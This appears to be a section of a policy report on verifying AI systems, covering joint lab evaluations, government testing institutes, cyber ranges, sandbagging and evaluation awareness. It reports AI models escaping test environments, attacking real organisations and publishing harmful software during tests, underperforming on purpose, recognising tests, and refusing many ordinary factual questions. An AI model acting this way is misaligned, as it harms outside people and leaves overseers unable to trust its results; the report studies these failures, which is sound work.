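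*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests, and OpenAI (2025) describes its own. In Anthropic's main test, a version of Claude played the user and invented the setting, starting from 250 prompts. It held about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns with each model, along with 250 longer ones, and another copy of Claude scored them.

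| Tester | What it tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Help with harmful requests | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated most readily; o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 were more cautious |
| Anthropic | Excessive agreement with users | Every model except o3 struggled to some degree |
| Anthropic | Sabotage hidden from an AI monitor | Claude models succeeded more often, which Anthropic attributes mostly to its test software |
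| OpenAI | Keeping a password secret | Both Claude models and o3 had perfect scores |
| OpenAI | Resistance to prompts that try to defeat safeguards | Claude models did worse than o3 and o4-mini |
| OpenAI | Factual questions without web access | Claude models refused up to 70%; o3 and o4-mini answered more and made more errors |
| OpenAI | Deception in 13 staged tasks | o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 did best overall |

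In Anthropic's tests, neither OpenAI's models nor Anthropic's own were egregiously misaligned, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave simulated users detailed help with bombs, drugs and terrorist attacks, often after a simple direct request. Claude Opus 4 did many of the same things, though usually after more persuasion.

The scores are not a sound basis for ranking the two companies' models. Each company had built some of its tests around the known weaknesses of its own models, which probably made those tests easier for the other company's models. Anthropic also ran OpenAI's models in a text format unfamiliar to them, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with their tools in about 6% of conversations. Anthropic could not use tests that required access to the models' private reasoning. Automatic grading also introduced errors. When a landlord asked how to disguise discrimination, Claude Opus 4 replied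 with lawful ways to screen tenants, but OpenAI's grader scored the answer as a failure.

Claude is unlikely to have simply favoured other Claude models when scoring, since it rarely had information identifying the model and OpenAI's o3 scored well. However, it could still have overlooked flaws that it shares with the models it scored.

The exercise was a better confidence-building measure than a system card. Each company published unflattering results about both itself and its competitor, and OpenAI got outside confirmation of problems it had already found. But the exercise covered only models that were already public. In September 2026, OpenAI halted training and testing of its most advanced models after one escaped its test environment and reached the open internet. A similar exchange would probably not have included that model.

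The exchange also depended on goodwill. Anthropic later withdrew OpenAI's special access after a dispute over terms of use, according to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*.

### Shared datasets and evaluations

Bowman and colleagues expected close coordination to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing because it takes a lot of organising. They saw more promise in publishing test materials for anyone to use. Anthropic has released several sets, including the test for hidden sabotage.

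Workshop participants also suggested that developers pool examples of requests that models should refuse, such as questions about chemical or biological weapons, so that small companies could test for dangers they lack the experts to explore. Export controls restrict what developers may share with foreigners, so many limit themselves to information the controls do not cover. A model could therefore pass a shared test and still give dangerous answers on the restricted material. Refusals also cover only dangers that someone has already discovered.

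Tests also become less informative as models improve. By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. The results did not show that the risk was high, either. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory study, but more powerful models were available before such studies ended.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

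A developer can also build confidence by promising to pause development under certain conditions. Anthropic did so in September 2023, when it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy required stronger safeguards before Anthropic went further with a model that approached a dangerous level of ability. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's wording, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work fell behind.

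Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that unilateral commitment. Anthropic's main reason was that the danger depends on what every developer does. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) added that governments had acted slowly and that some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. It had also found that models could come close to a danger threshold without anyone being able to tell whether they had crossed it.

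Thresholds that are hard to verify are a serious problem for any confidence-building measure. European states could agree to report exercises of 13,000 troops because observers can count troops. But nobody outside Anthropic could have told with much confidence when its promise to pause applied, and the company itself was often unsure.

The argument about competitors is weaker. A pause by one company might achieve little, but the promise was valuable partly because it did not depend on what other companies did. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, which gives companies a reason to loosen their commitments further.

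Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since revised, replaced the old promise with two conditional ones. Anthropic promised to delay a highly capable model if it had clear evidence that it was well ahead of competitors and could not make a strong case that it had contained catastrophic risk. It also promised to delay if it had strong evidence that every competitor with such a model could make that case and its own protections were weaker than theirs. Anthropic would therefore be free of the second promise if even one such competitor was secretive. Anthropic conceded in the policy that it would often lack the information to know whether either condition held. Such promises require reliable evidence about rivals, which system cards and exchanges of public models do not yet provide.

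### The critics' statement and the six-week delay

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of scientists, lawyers and technology executives published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Some wanted to slow AI down, and others wanted to speed it up. The signatories accused Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. They also alleged that it had "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for self-serving regulation.

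It is unfair to say Anthropic made the February change quietly, because the company announced it and explained it at length. The charge that it is racing has better support. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* reports that Anthropic's filing for investors described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude can help build the next. The article also reports that the Center for AI Safety alleges Anthropic tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York. Anthropic says the principles behind policies like its own helped inform SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Both could be true, since a company can support a transparency law and still lobby against its stricter clauses. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reported that the company did not immediately respond to the statement.

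On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company also paused the general release of new advanced models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for AI research, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei said no particular incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety progress was unsatisfactory in January.

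Anthropic's delay is evidence against the claim that it will slow down only if its competitors do. But the delay is much less useful to a rival than a binding commitment, because Anthropic alone decides when its progress is satisfactory. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research has continued and will make up some of the lost time. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much the company has slowed. Amodei argues that only a law can make every developer comply.

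## Government institutes that test frontier models

Since 2023, the British and US governments have employed specialists to test frontier models before the public can use them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are the nearest thing to a regulatory sandbox for these models, because developers give them unfinished models to examine on agreed terms. But neither institute is a regulator, and neither offers regulatory relief or decides whether a model may go on sale.

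### Access by agreement

AISI belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and developers give it access voluntarily, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. CAISI, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported in May 2026 that CAISI still had no permanent legal standing because Congress had not passed any of the draft bills that would provide it.

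Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI that month. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements, so the five largest American frontier developers now all take part. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

Developers get free testing by people with unusual skills. In July 2025 CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and found two security flaws. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI's staff at first thought nobody could exploit the flaws, but then combined them with another kind of attack and got past the product's protections about half the time. An attacker could have taken over the user's session and impersonated the user on other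 websites. OpenAI says the testing led to quick repairs, which is probably true, but companies have less reason to publicise findings they chose not to act on.

### What the testers receive

An institute usually tests a model through an interface while the model stays on the developer's computers. For tests of dangerous abilities, developers often supply a version with reduced safeguards or none. With its safeguards on, a model might refuse every request for help with a cyberattack, and the testers would not learn what it could do without them. The public cannot use the version tested, so a separate test is needed to measure how well the safeguards hold.

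Access to documents and staff varies more. CAISI's early access to ChatGPT Agent helped its team understand how the product was built, which the interface alone would not have shown. Outside evaluators generally get limited information and little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for developers to give them "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means in practice. Too little access can make a dangerous model look safe, or a safe one look dangerous if testers have to guess at what they cannot see.

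Giving testers more access also creates risks, since an unfiltered model is an attractive target for theft. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, sets out the kinds of access that outside testers might need, the security risks of each, and controls to reduce those risks. CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified facilities, which reduces the risk of theft but makes the results harder to publish.

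NIST's announcement does not specify how long CAISI has to test each model. Under the White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, developers may give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before the models go to other trusted partners. The length of access matters because a model's score depends on how long it may work. AISI found that raising the limit on computing power changes both the measured ability of AI agents and the apparent speed of progress, so a hurried test is likely to underestimate a model's ability.

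Both institutes give their findings first to the developer, which decides whether to change the product. CAISI also shares them across the US government through a taskforce of national security experts, while AISI publishes many of its results. Neither institute has to produce anything like an exit report for each model, so outsiders cannot tell how many tests went badly.

### Can a government now block a release?

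The June order explicitly rules out a licensing system, stating that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory approval of new models. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered". The order gives NIST only a consulting role and does not mention CAISI by name.

Other parts of the US government have shown that they can keep a model from the public. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and it got clearance for a broad launch in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that these steps amount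 to licensing, because a company that has seen a competitor lose its product will not treat the government's next request as optional.

The Center is a progressive think tank and a critic of the administration, but its argument is the stronger one here. OpenAI's compliance was voluntary only in that nobody had yet ordered it. "Licensing" is too generous a word, though, because an ordinary licensing system has published criteria and a way to appeal. The administration finished its framework for testing covered models in August but had not released it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner, who also wrote the Center's article, found in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and points out that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it let developers share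 them with foreign governments.

A frontier developer may have seen the American framework in private, but nobody else can judge whether the government applied it fairly. The Center thinks the controls on Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to give presidents a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure and court review. That would be closer to a regulatory sandbox than the current arrangement is.

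### Washington asks to go first

In September 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with Britain's AISI until the US government had tested them. An American official said Washington wanted to secure its own systems before partners saw the models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not give AISI Claude Mythos 5.1, the second model it had declined to submit within a month. AISI's head, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

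The American reason has some merit, because a few weeks' warning gives a government time to repair its networks. But British hospitals and banks run much of the same software, and AISI and its American counterpart had agreed in 2024 to share access to models and test them jointly. By 11 October the administration had dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which cites the Telegraph.

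Britain quickly regained access, but the dispute showed how weak AISI's position is. Most of the models it wants to test belong to American companies, so it needs the goodwill of each company and, in practice, of the White House. A statutory right to test would help only with models that a company wants to sell in Britain, and the company could respond by delaying the launch there.

### A simulated company with no planted way in

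In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. The fictional company does sensitive commercial research and has separate systems for office work, administration and research. AISI built the network with the American security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences. Unlike earlier AISI networks, it did not contain a deliberate route for an attacker to discover. It took five months to build, and AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

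Each model started on a computer connected to the network, without a login. Its goal was to gain administrative control of the research systems, and AISI gave it no further guidance. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, gives the number of runs, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median times and costs:

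| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The fastest success took GPT-6.2 Astra 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

The model succeeded in all twelve attacks, but its true success rate could still be as low as about 78%, by the calculation used for SmartGuideline's 436 answers. That calculation covers only this simulated company's network. The attacks are good evidence of how the model performs there, but much weaker evidence of how it would perform on other companies' networks.

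The most awkward limitation is that AISI set up the network incorrectly, which let the models reach protected internal systems from the start, without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. AISI calls this "assumed compromise". The test therefore measured what a model can do once it has access to internal systems, not whether it can gain that access. The comparison between models is probably still valid, provided GPT-5.6 Sol had the same initial access and still failed.

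Zero Energy also had no security staff or AI system to watch for intruders and respond to them, only automatic protection on its computers. A human team would have had about 15 hours to notice a typical GPT-6.2 Astra attack, but the test cannot show whether they would have noticed it. AISI tested the models without their usual safeguards and turned off one Windows security feature that did not work well in the simulation.

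Other differences from real life made the test harder for the models. They had no human expert to steer them, and AISI thinks that better supporting software or a larger budget could improve their results. The simulated company also had no forgotten old servers or careless employees, which real attackers often depend on. But it also had no cloud services, so its network was unlike those of most modern companies.

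The NCSC's reading seems about right. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, said the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. He advised organisations to review any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier and to fix known flaws within hours rather than days.

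Safeguards on the Astra models would not protect those organisations for long. AISI estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's filters, trail the frontier by four to six months in cyber ability. Haigh therefore expects open models comparable to Astra to appear during 2027. The evaluation's main value to defenders may be the few months of warning it gives them.

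### Tests that reached real systems

AISI had good reason to run Zero Energy with the internet off. Over the summer of 2026, AI companies and AISI itself disclosed that models undergoing cybersecurity tests had acted against real people and organisations. In the Hugging Face case, which OpenAI disclosed on 21 July, the models first broke out of their test environment. The cases that followed are more useful to anyone who hosts tests, because the models did not have to break out.

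Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July and added a fourth incident in September. All four happened in test environments built by one outside partner. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that AISI disclosed a case of its own on 4 August, in which the testers had allowed internet access on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the agents needed it to download tools.

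| | Anthropic's incidents | AISI's incident |
|---|---|---|
| Runs involved | 7, across four incidents | 10 of 122 |
| Internet access | Open by mistake | Open by choice |
| Gap in the instructions | Did not say which systems were fair targets | Did not forbid acting against outsiders |
| Discovery | Later searches of the records | A security alert about three days after the behaviour began |

In the most serious Anthropic incident, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. In another, a model attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, by Irregular, a firm that builds such evaluations, explains one incident the same way. Irregular's staff had believed that nobody used the invented company name, but it matched a real internet domain. Johnson reported for CyberScoop that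 Irregular also told one developer about related incidents at other labs in the same test environment. Several companies had relied on the same supplier, so a single mistake exposed all of them.

AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two in a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. The Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%. This percentage is a poor guide to how often the model would misbehave elsewhere, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and accounts behind, and later agents found and used them. The worst action was an attempt to get harmful code into a public software project, which failed because a human maintainer refused the code. AISI's investigation found no resulting real-world harm, but it acknowledges that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases.

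### Whose fault was it?

In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models, which had repeatedly written in their reasoning that their surroundings were simulated. It retracted much of that explanation in its September assessment, and now thinks the models dismissed strong evidence that the internet was real and pursued their tasks recklessly. When its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 record with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide their actions, and no goals beyond the assigned task.

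The revised account is more convincing, but the people who set up the tests are still responsible for how they did so. Anthropic believes none of its incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. A host cannot retrain a developer's model and has to assume it may behave badly, since tests are often meant to find bad behaviour.

Waiting for better-behaved models would be a mistake. In Anthropic's re-creation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Even 30% is far too high for a test environment that might be open to the internet. Newer models can also behave worse. In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

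### What a host has to check

The most basic precaution is to confirm from inside the test environment, before any model runs, that nothing outside is reachable. Telling the model in its instructions that it has no internet access is not a safeguard. If a test needs outside tools, the host can load them beforehand or allow connections only to named addresses. AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access each time and is adding finer network controls. Invented companies should have domain names that internet standards reserve for testing, such as those ending in ".test", so that they cannot match a real business's domain.

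The host should also make sure the task has a permitted solution. In some of AISI's runs, an error in the instructions suggested that the agent could succeed only by going outside the exercise. Anthropic had never tested a model in an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs about whether it was real. AISI does not think impossible tasks explain all the misbehavior, because some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

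A person or an automated system has to monitor a test as it runs. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert on 28 July, but the alert came from its general security monitoring, which had detected unusual data leaving the system. AISI had no monitoring designed for the evaluation itself. Anthropic was slower, and its first search, of about 141,000 records, missed the fourth incident, which dated from January. It then scanned 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, without finding another case as serious.

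Anthropic's experiments also suggest that a monitor should give more weight to where data is going than to the model's explanation. One set of monitors that read the models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led them to treat the targets as simulated. The company's new monitors that can block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour in the company's tests.

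Unclear responsibility is harder to correct than network settings. A developer may assume that its supplier checked the isolation, while the supplier assumes that the developer will supervise the run. Anthropic has set requirements for partners that run its unreleased models without safeguards. It has also given METR, an evaluator that had already reviewed its internal data, wide access to investigate for an initial eight weeks. AISI also plans a review by METR. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that OpenAI paused some of its riskiest work, introduced stricter isolation and temporarily slowed its testing.

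These measures will not remove every error. Zero Energy, which AISI ran after its own incident, had no internet access, but its internal network still had a fault. Because the outer boundary held, the fault only made a result harder to interpret. A host that expects mistakes can design its test environment so that most of them have similarly limited effects.

### Testing together, and testing in secret

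The institutes also test models jointly. The British and American institutes examined Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release in late 2024. In July 2026 they jointly assessed Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and concluded that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber ability. A shared conclusion is more credible than one institute's opinion, especially about a rival country's product, but it does not show that the two would have agreed if they had worked separately.

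A wider network of institutes has tried to make such comparisons possible. In an exercise that AISI described in July 2025, Singapore's institute led tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and AISI led tests for cybersecurity. The fraud and leak tests used two models as agents in nine languages and examined how well AI models could judge the agents' behaviour. Testing in several languages matters because a model that refuses to help with fraud in English may agree in another.

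The participants were mainly looking for problems in their methods, so the exercise offers limited evidence on how closely their results agree. Starting with methods was sensible because two institutes can get different scores from the same model if they allow it different amounts of time, word a task differently or disagree about what counts as a failure. Institutes also have to check how a model reached its answer, since AISI has found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber ability. In July 2026, AISI reported that the network had met in Seoul to continue its work on shared practice and open questions about measurement.

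American policy is moving towards tests that are harder to compare. The June order calls for a classified process to measure models' cyber abilities and set the threshold for a covered model. Keeping the test questions secret prevents developers from training a model on them, so a high score is more likely to reflect real ability. But if the method and the threshold are also secret, outsiders cannot judge whether the test is sound, and an allied institute cannot repeat it unless the US government shares the material. The government could publish the method, some sample tasks and the error rates with little loss of security, while withholding the questions. AISI could then write its own questions to the same design and see whether the two institutes reached the same result.

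## What these instruments can and cannot verify about an AI system

Some claims about an AI system are much easier to check than others, depending partly on the claim and partly on how much the developer lets the checker see. A regulator can confirm that a chatbot answers tax questions correctly by asking it tax questions, but nobody outside a company can yet confirm that the company has no undeclared model running in its data centres.

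### Levels of access

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three depths of access to a model. With black-box access, an evaluator can send the model questions and read its answers, and sometimes its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. It also lets evaluators fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples. White-box access shows the evaluator the model's whole internal state. Deeper access makes results more reliable but also makes leaks and theft more likely.

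Evaluators also need time. The European code of practice for general-purpose models treats 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues think evaluators with so little time can usually find only the obvious problems.

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" differently, to describe the access of a business that holds the logs and settings of a model it bought. It says that after an accident, the typical outside regulator has only black-box access and depends on the developer for anything more. A regulatory sandbox has an advantage because the testing plan can set the regulator's access before anything goes wrong.

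The table lists six common claims, roughly from the easiest to check to the hardest.

| Claim | Best evidence | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| The system does a defined task well | Fresh, randomly chosen cases with independent grading | Black-box |
| The system tested is the one in use | A hardware-signed record that ties the test and later answers to one model file | Secure hardware where the model runs |
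| The model lacks a dangerous ability | Repeated failure with a large budget and after fine-tuning | At least grey-box |
| It behaves outside the test as it did inside | Records of real use, and experiments on the model's internals | Usage logs and white-box |
| A training run stayed below a limit | An account of chip time, checked against the hardware | Data centres and training records |
| The developer runs nothing undeclared | An account of all its chips, supported by staff interviews | The whole organisation |

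The order is debatable. Computing power comes lower because the equipment and access needed to verify it mostly do not exist yet, but it is a physical quantity, so in principle it should be easier to verify than the absence of an ability.

### What 250 clean reviews show

Performance on a defined task is the easiest claim to check because the checker can write new cases and knows what a good answer looks like. The checker should still look at how the model got its answers. AISI describes a cyber evaluation that a setup error had made impossible to solve. The model tried to reach the institute's own evaluation systems by running code on an outside service. If it had succeeded, the score alone could have been badly misleading.

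The calculation used for SmartGuideline's 436 answers gives a simple rule for any clean review. If reviewers find no serious error in *n* randomly chosen cases, the 95% upper bound on the error rate *p* is about 3/*n*:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

In Utah's trial, a group of medicines can leave full physician review after 250 prescriptions. If reviewers find no serious errors in those 250, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1.2%. That figure assumes reviewers catch every serious error. If they catch only half, the true rate could be as high as 2.4%.

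Later spot checks are weaker than they sound. Suppose 1,000 renewals contain 10 errors and physicians review a random 10% of them. Each error has a 90% chance of escaping review, so the chance that all 10 escape is

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

With a 5% sample, which the Utah plan also allows, the figure is about 60%. Spot checks will eventually detect a steady stream of mistakes, but by then most of the affected patients will already have received their tablets.

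Rare disasters are much harder to find this way. If one case in 100,000 ends in a death, a review of 250 cases has a 0.25% chance of including one. Reviewers would need about 300,000 cases without a death to show that the rate was probably no higher than one in 100,000, and any substantial change to the system would weaken that evidence. A product with millions of users could cause dozens of deaths at a rate too low for any sandbox trial of ordinary size to detect.

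The calculation also holds only if future cases resemble the reviewed ones, and an attacker will try to make sure they do not. Suppose one phrasing in 10,000 gets past a system's safeguards. A random sample of 250 requests has only a 2.5% chance of including one. An attacker who automatically tries 30,000 phrasings has a 95% chance of finding one, and can then keep using it while it works. Charnock and colleagues note that in black-box testing generally, the space of possible inputs is too large for sampling to cover efficiently. Red-teaming helps because the testers also search for failures, but a clean result shows only that this team found no failures in the time it had.

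### Is it the same system?

A test result is of little use to customers if they get a different model from the one that passed. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) points out that red-team tests do not show whether the model in service is the expected version. A provider might switch to a cheaper model, or send some requests to another version when its computers are busy.

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested whether a customer could detect such a switch. One method is to train a classifier to recognise a model by its writing. In earlier work, this had identified different models about 98% of the time and distinguished larger from smaller models of the same family about 80% of the time. But when Cai and colleagues used classifiers to distinguish each of four models from compressed versions of it, they were right about half the time, no better than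 chance. Asking a model what it is does not work well either, since the provider can instruct it to give another name.

A dishonest provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. The probabilities a model assigns to each word are stronger evidence than the words alone, but not every provider reveals them. According to *CertClaim* (2026), existing methods compare a service with the claimed model in a single configuration, so even an honest provider can appear to have swapped the model if it changes its standing instructions or sampling settings.

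Secure hardware offers a more direct solution. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that even the computer's owner cannot read or alter. The developer loads the encrypted model and the auditor loads the encrypted test, so neither sees the other's material. The hardware computes a digital fingerprint of each, runs the test, and signs a record that links both fingerprints to the result. Later, when a customer uses the model on similar hardware, the system checks that the model's fingerprint still matches and signs each answer.

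Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1, a small open model. It produced about two tokens (pieces of words) per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary AI chip, and each token cost about 48 times as much. They expect AI chips with built-in security to cut the extra cost to as little as five times. Everyone also has to trust the hardware's manufacturer, which is hard when the two sides are the United States and China. A signed record shows which test was run on which model, but it doesn't make a poor test more informative.

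A simpler arrangement might be enough for a domestic sandbox. The developer could promise to report every change of model or settings, and the authority could inspect the deployment records without notice. That would catch carelessness and most mix-ups, though not a determined fraud.

### When a test fails to find an ability

A model that breaks into a simulated network has shown that it can, but a failed attempt has several possible explanations. The model may lack the ability, it may have refused or underperformed on purpose, or it may have had too little time, poor tools or unhelpful instructions. Testers call the work of drawing out what a model can do "elicitation", and a failure may reflect poor elicitation as well as the model's own limits.

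The token budget alone can make a large difference to an evaluation's result. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would therefore have recorded a failure every time. On the institute's narrower cyber tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of task that frontier models could reliably complete from about two hours of skilled human work to about 14.

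AISI therefore recommends reporting results as a curve across different budgets. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the score is only a minimum estimate of what the system can do. A flat curve is better evidence of a real limit, but only for the tools and instructions the testers used. The same caution applies to GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on the Zero Energy network.

A test that fails to find a dangerous ability is still some evidence that the model lacks it. For example, an evaluator might think there is a 50% chance that a model has the ability, and that the test would reveal it 60% of the time if the model had it. If the test finds nothing, the estimate should fall to about 29%, but a regulator would hardly treat that as proof of absence. For the estimate to fall below 5%, the test would have to reveal the ability about 95% of the time, and evaluators rarely know how sensitive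 their tests are.

The problem gets worse if a model hides what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a contest between two teams at AISI and its partners. One team prepared five models, two of them trained to do badly on certain tests unless a password appeared in the question. The other team had to identify those two. After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internals, it classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one of the sandbagging models and wrongly flagged the three others.

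The investigators then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Fine-tuning on a single correct example from the test restored the hidden ability in both sandbagging models. But it sometimes improved the harmless models too, so the investigators could not always tell hidden ability from ordinary learning. They still classified only two of the five models correctly.

A regulator mainly needs to know how dangerous a model could be, so restoring the ability matters more than detecting the sandbagging. The experiment is therefore a strong argument for letting outside testers fine-tune models, but it has limits. All the sandbagging models came from one base model, and they hid their abilities in a simple way that may be unusually easy to undo. The tests also had clear right answers, which a test of, say, help with a biological weapon might not have. However, the first team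 deliberately trained its models to deceive the investigators, so accidental sandbagging could be easier to detect.

AISI reported in December 2025 that models could underperform when told to, but it had no evidence that they did so spontaneously, according to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). OpenAI has since found some examples of strategic underperformance in its tests of GPT-6 Astra, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*.

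### Behaviour when nobody is testing

Unlike a car in a crash test, an AI model can often detect that it is undergoing a safety test, and it might then behave better than it would with real users.

The most careful recent measurement comes from *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether 12 models could tell evaluations from real use. The test used 746 records of AI conversations and coding sessions, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen evaluation record as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

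These scores measure what models can do when asked directly. A model might never consider the question during a task, and Li and colleagues did not study whether models act on their answers. Their examples of real use also came from public collections, which may differ from a company's traffic.

Other studies looked at what models do unprompted. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs on some tests. In November 2026, OpenAI reported how often six of its models voiced suspicion that they were being evaluated. The rate was between 57% and 83.7% on one test, depending on the model, and between 4.6% and 23.5% in real coding work, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). Models may also detect that they are being tested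 without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), researchers could tell test prompts from real-use prompts by reading the internal activity of each of the six models they examined.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes evidence for and against the idea that AI models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do this, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. Their experiment shows that a test can miss such behaviour and that white-box access can help expose it, but not how often ordinary models act this way. Li and colleagues cite several other experiments in which changing a model's internal sense of being tested altered its behaviour on safety tests. Knecht and colleagues (2026), however, found that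 when reasoning models say they are being tested, it makes little difference to what they do.

The evidence so far is a reason to treat safety tests with caution rather than to dismiss them as worthless. Results should carry less weight when a model easily recognises the test, and Li and colleagues want evaluators to publish a recognition score alongside each safety result. One outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation, which was more useful to a regulator than a favourable result that nobody could interpret.

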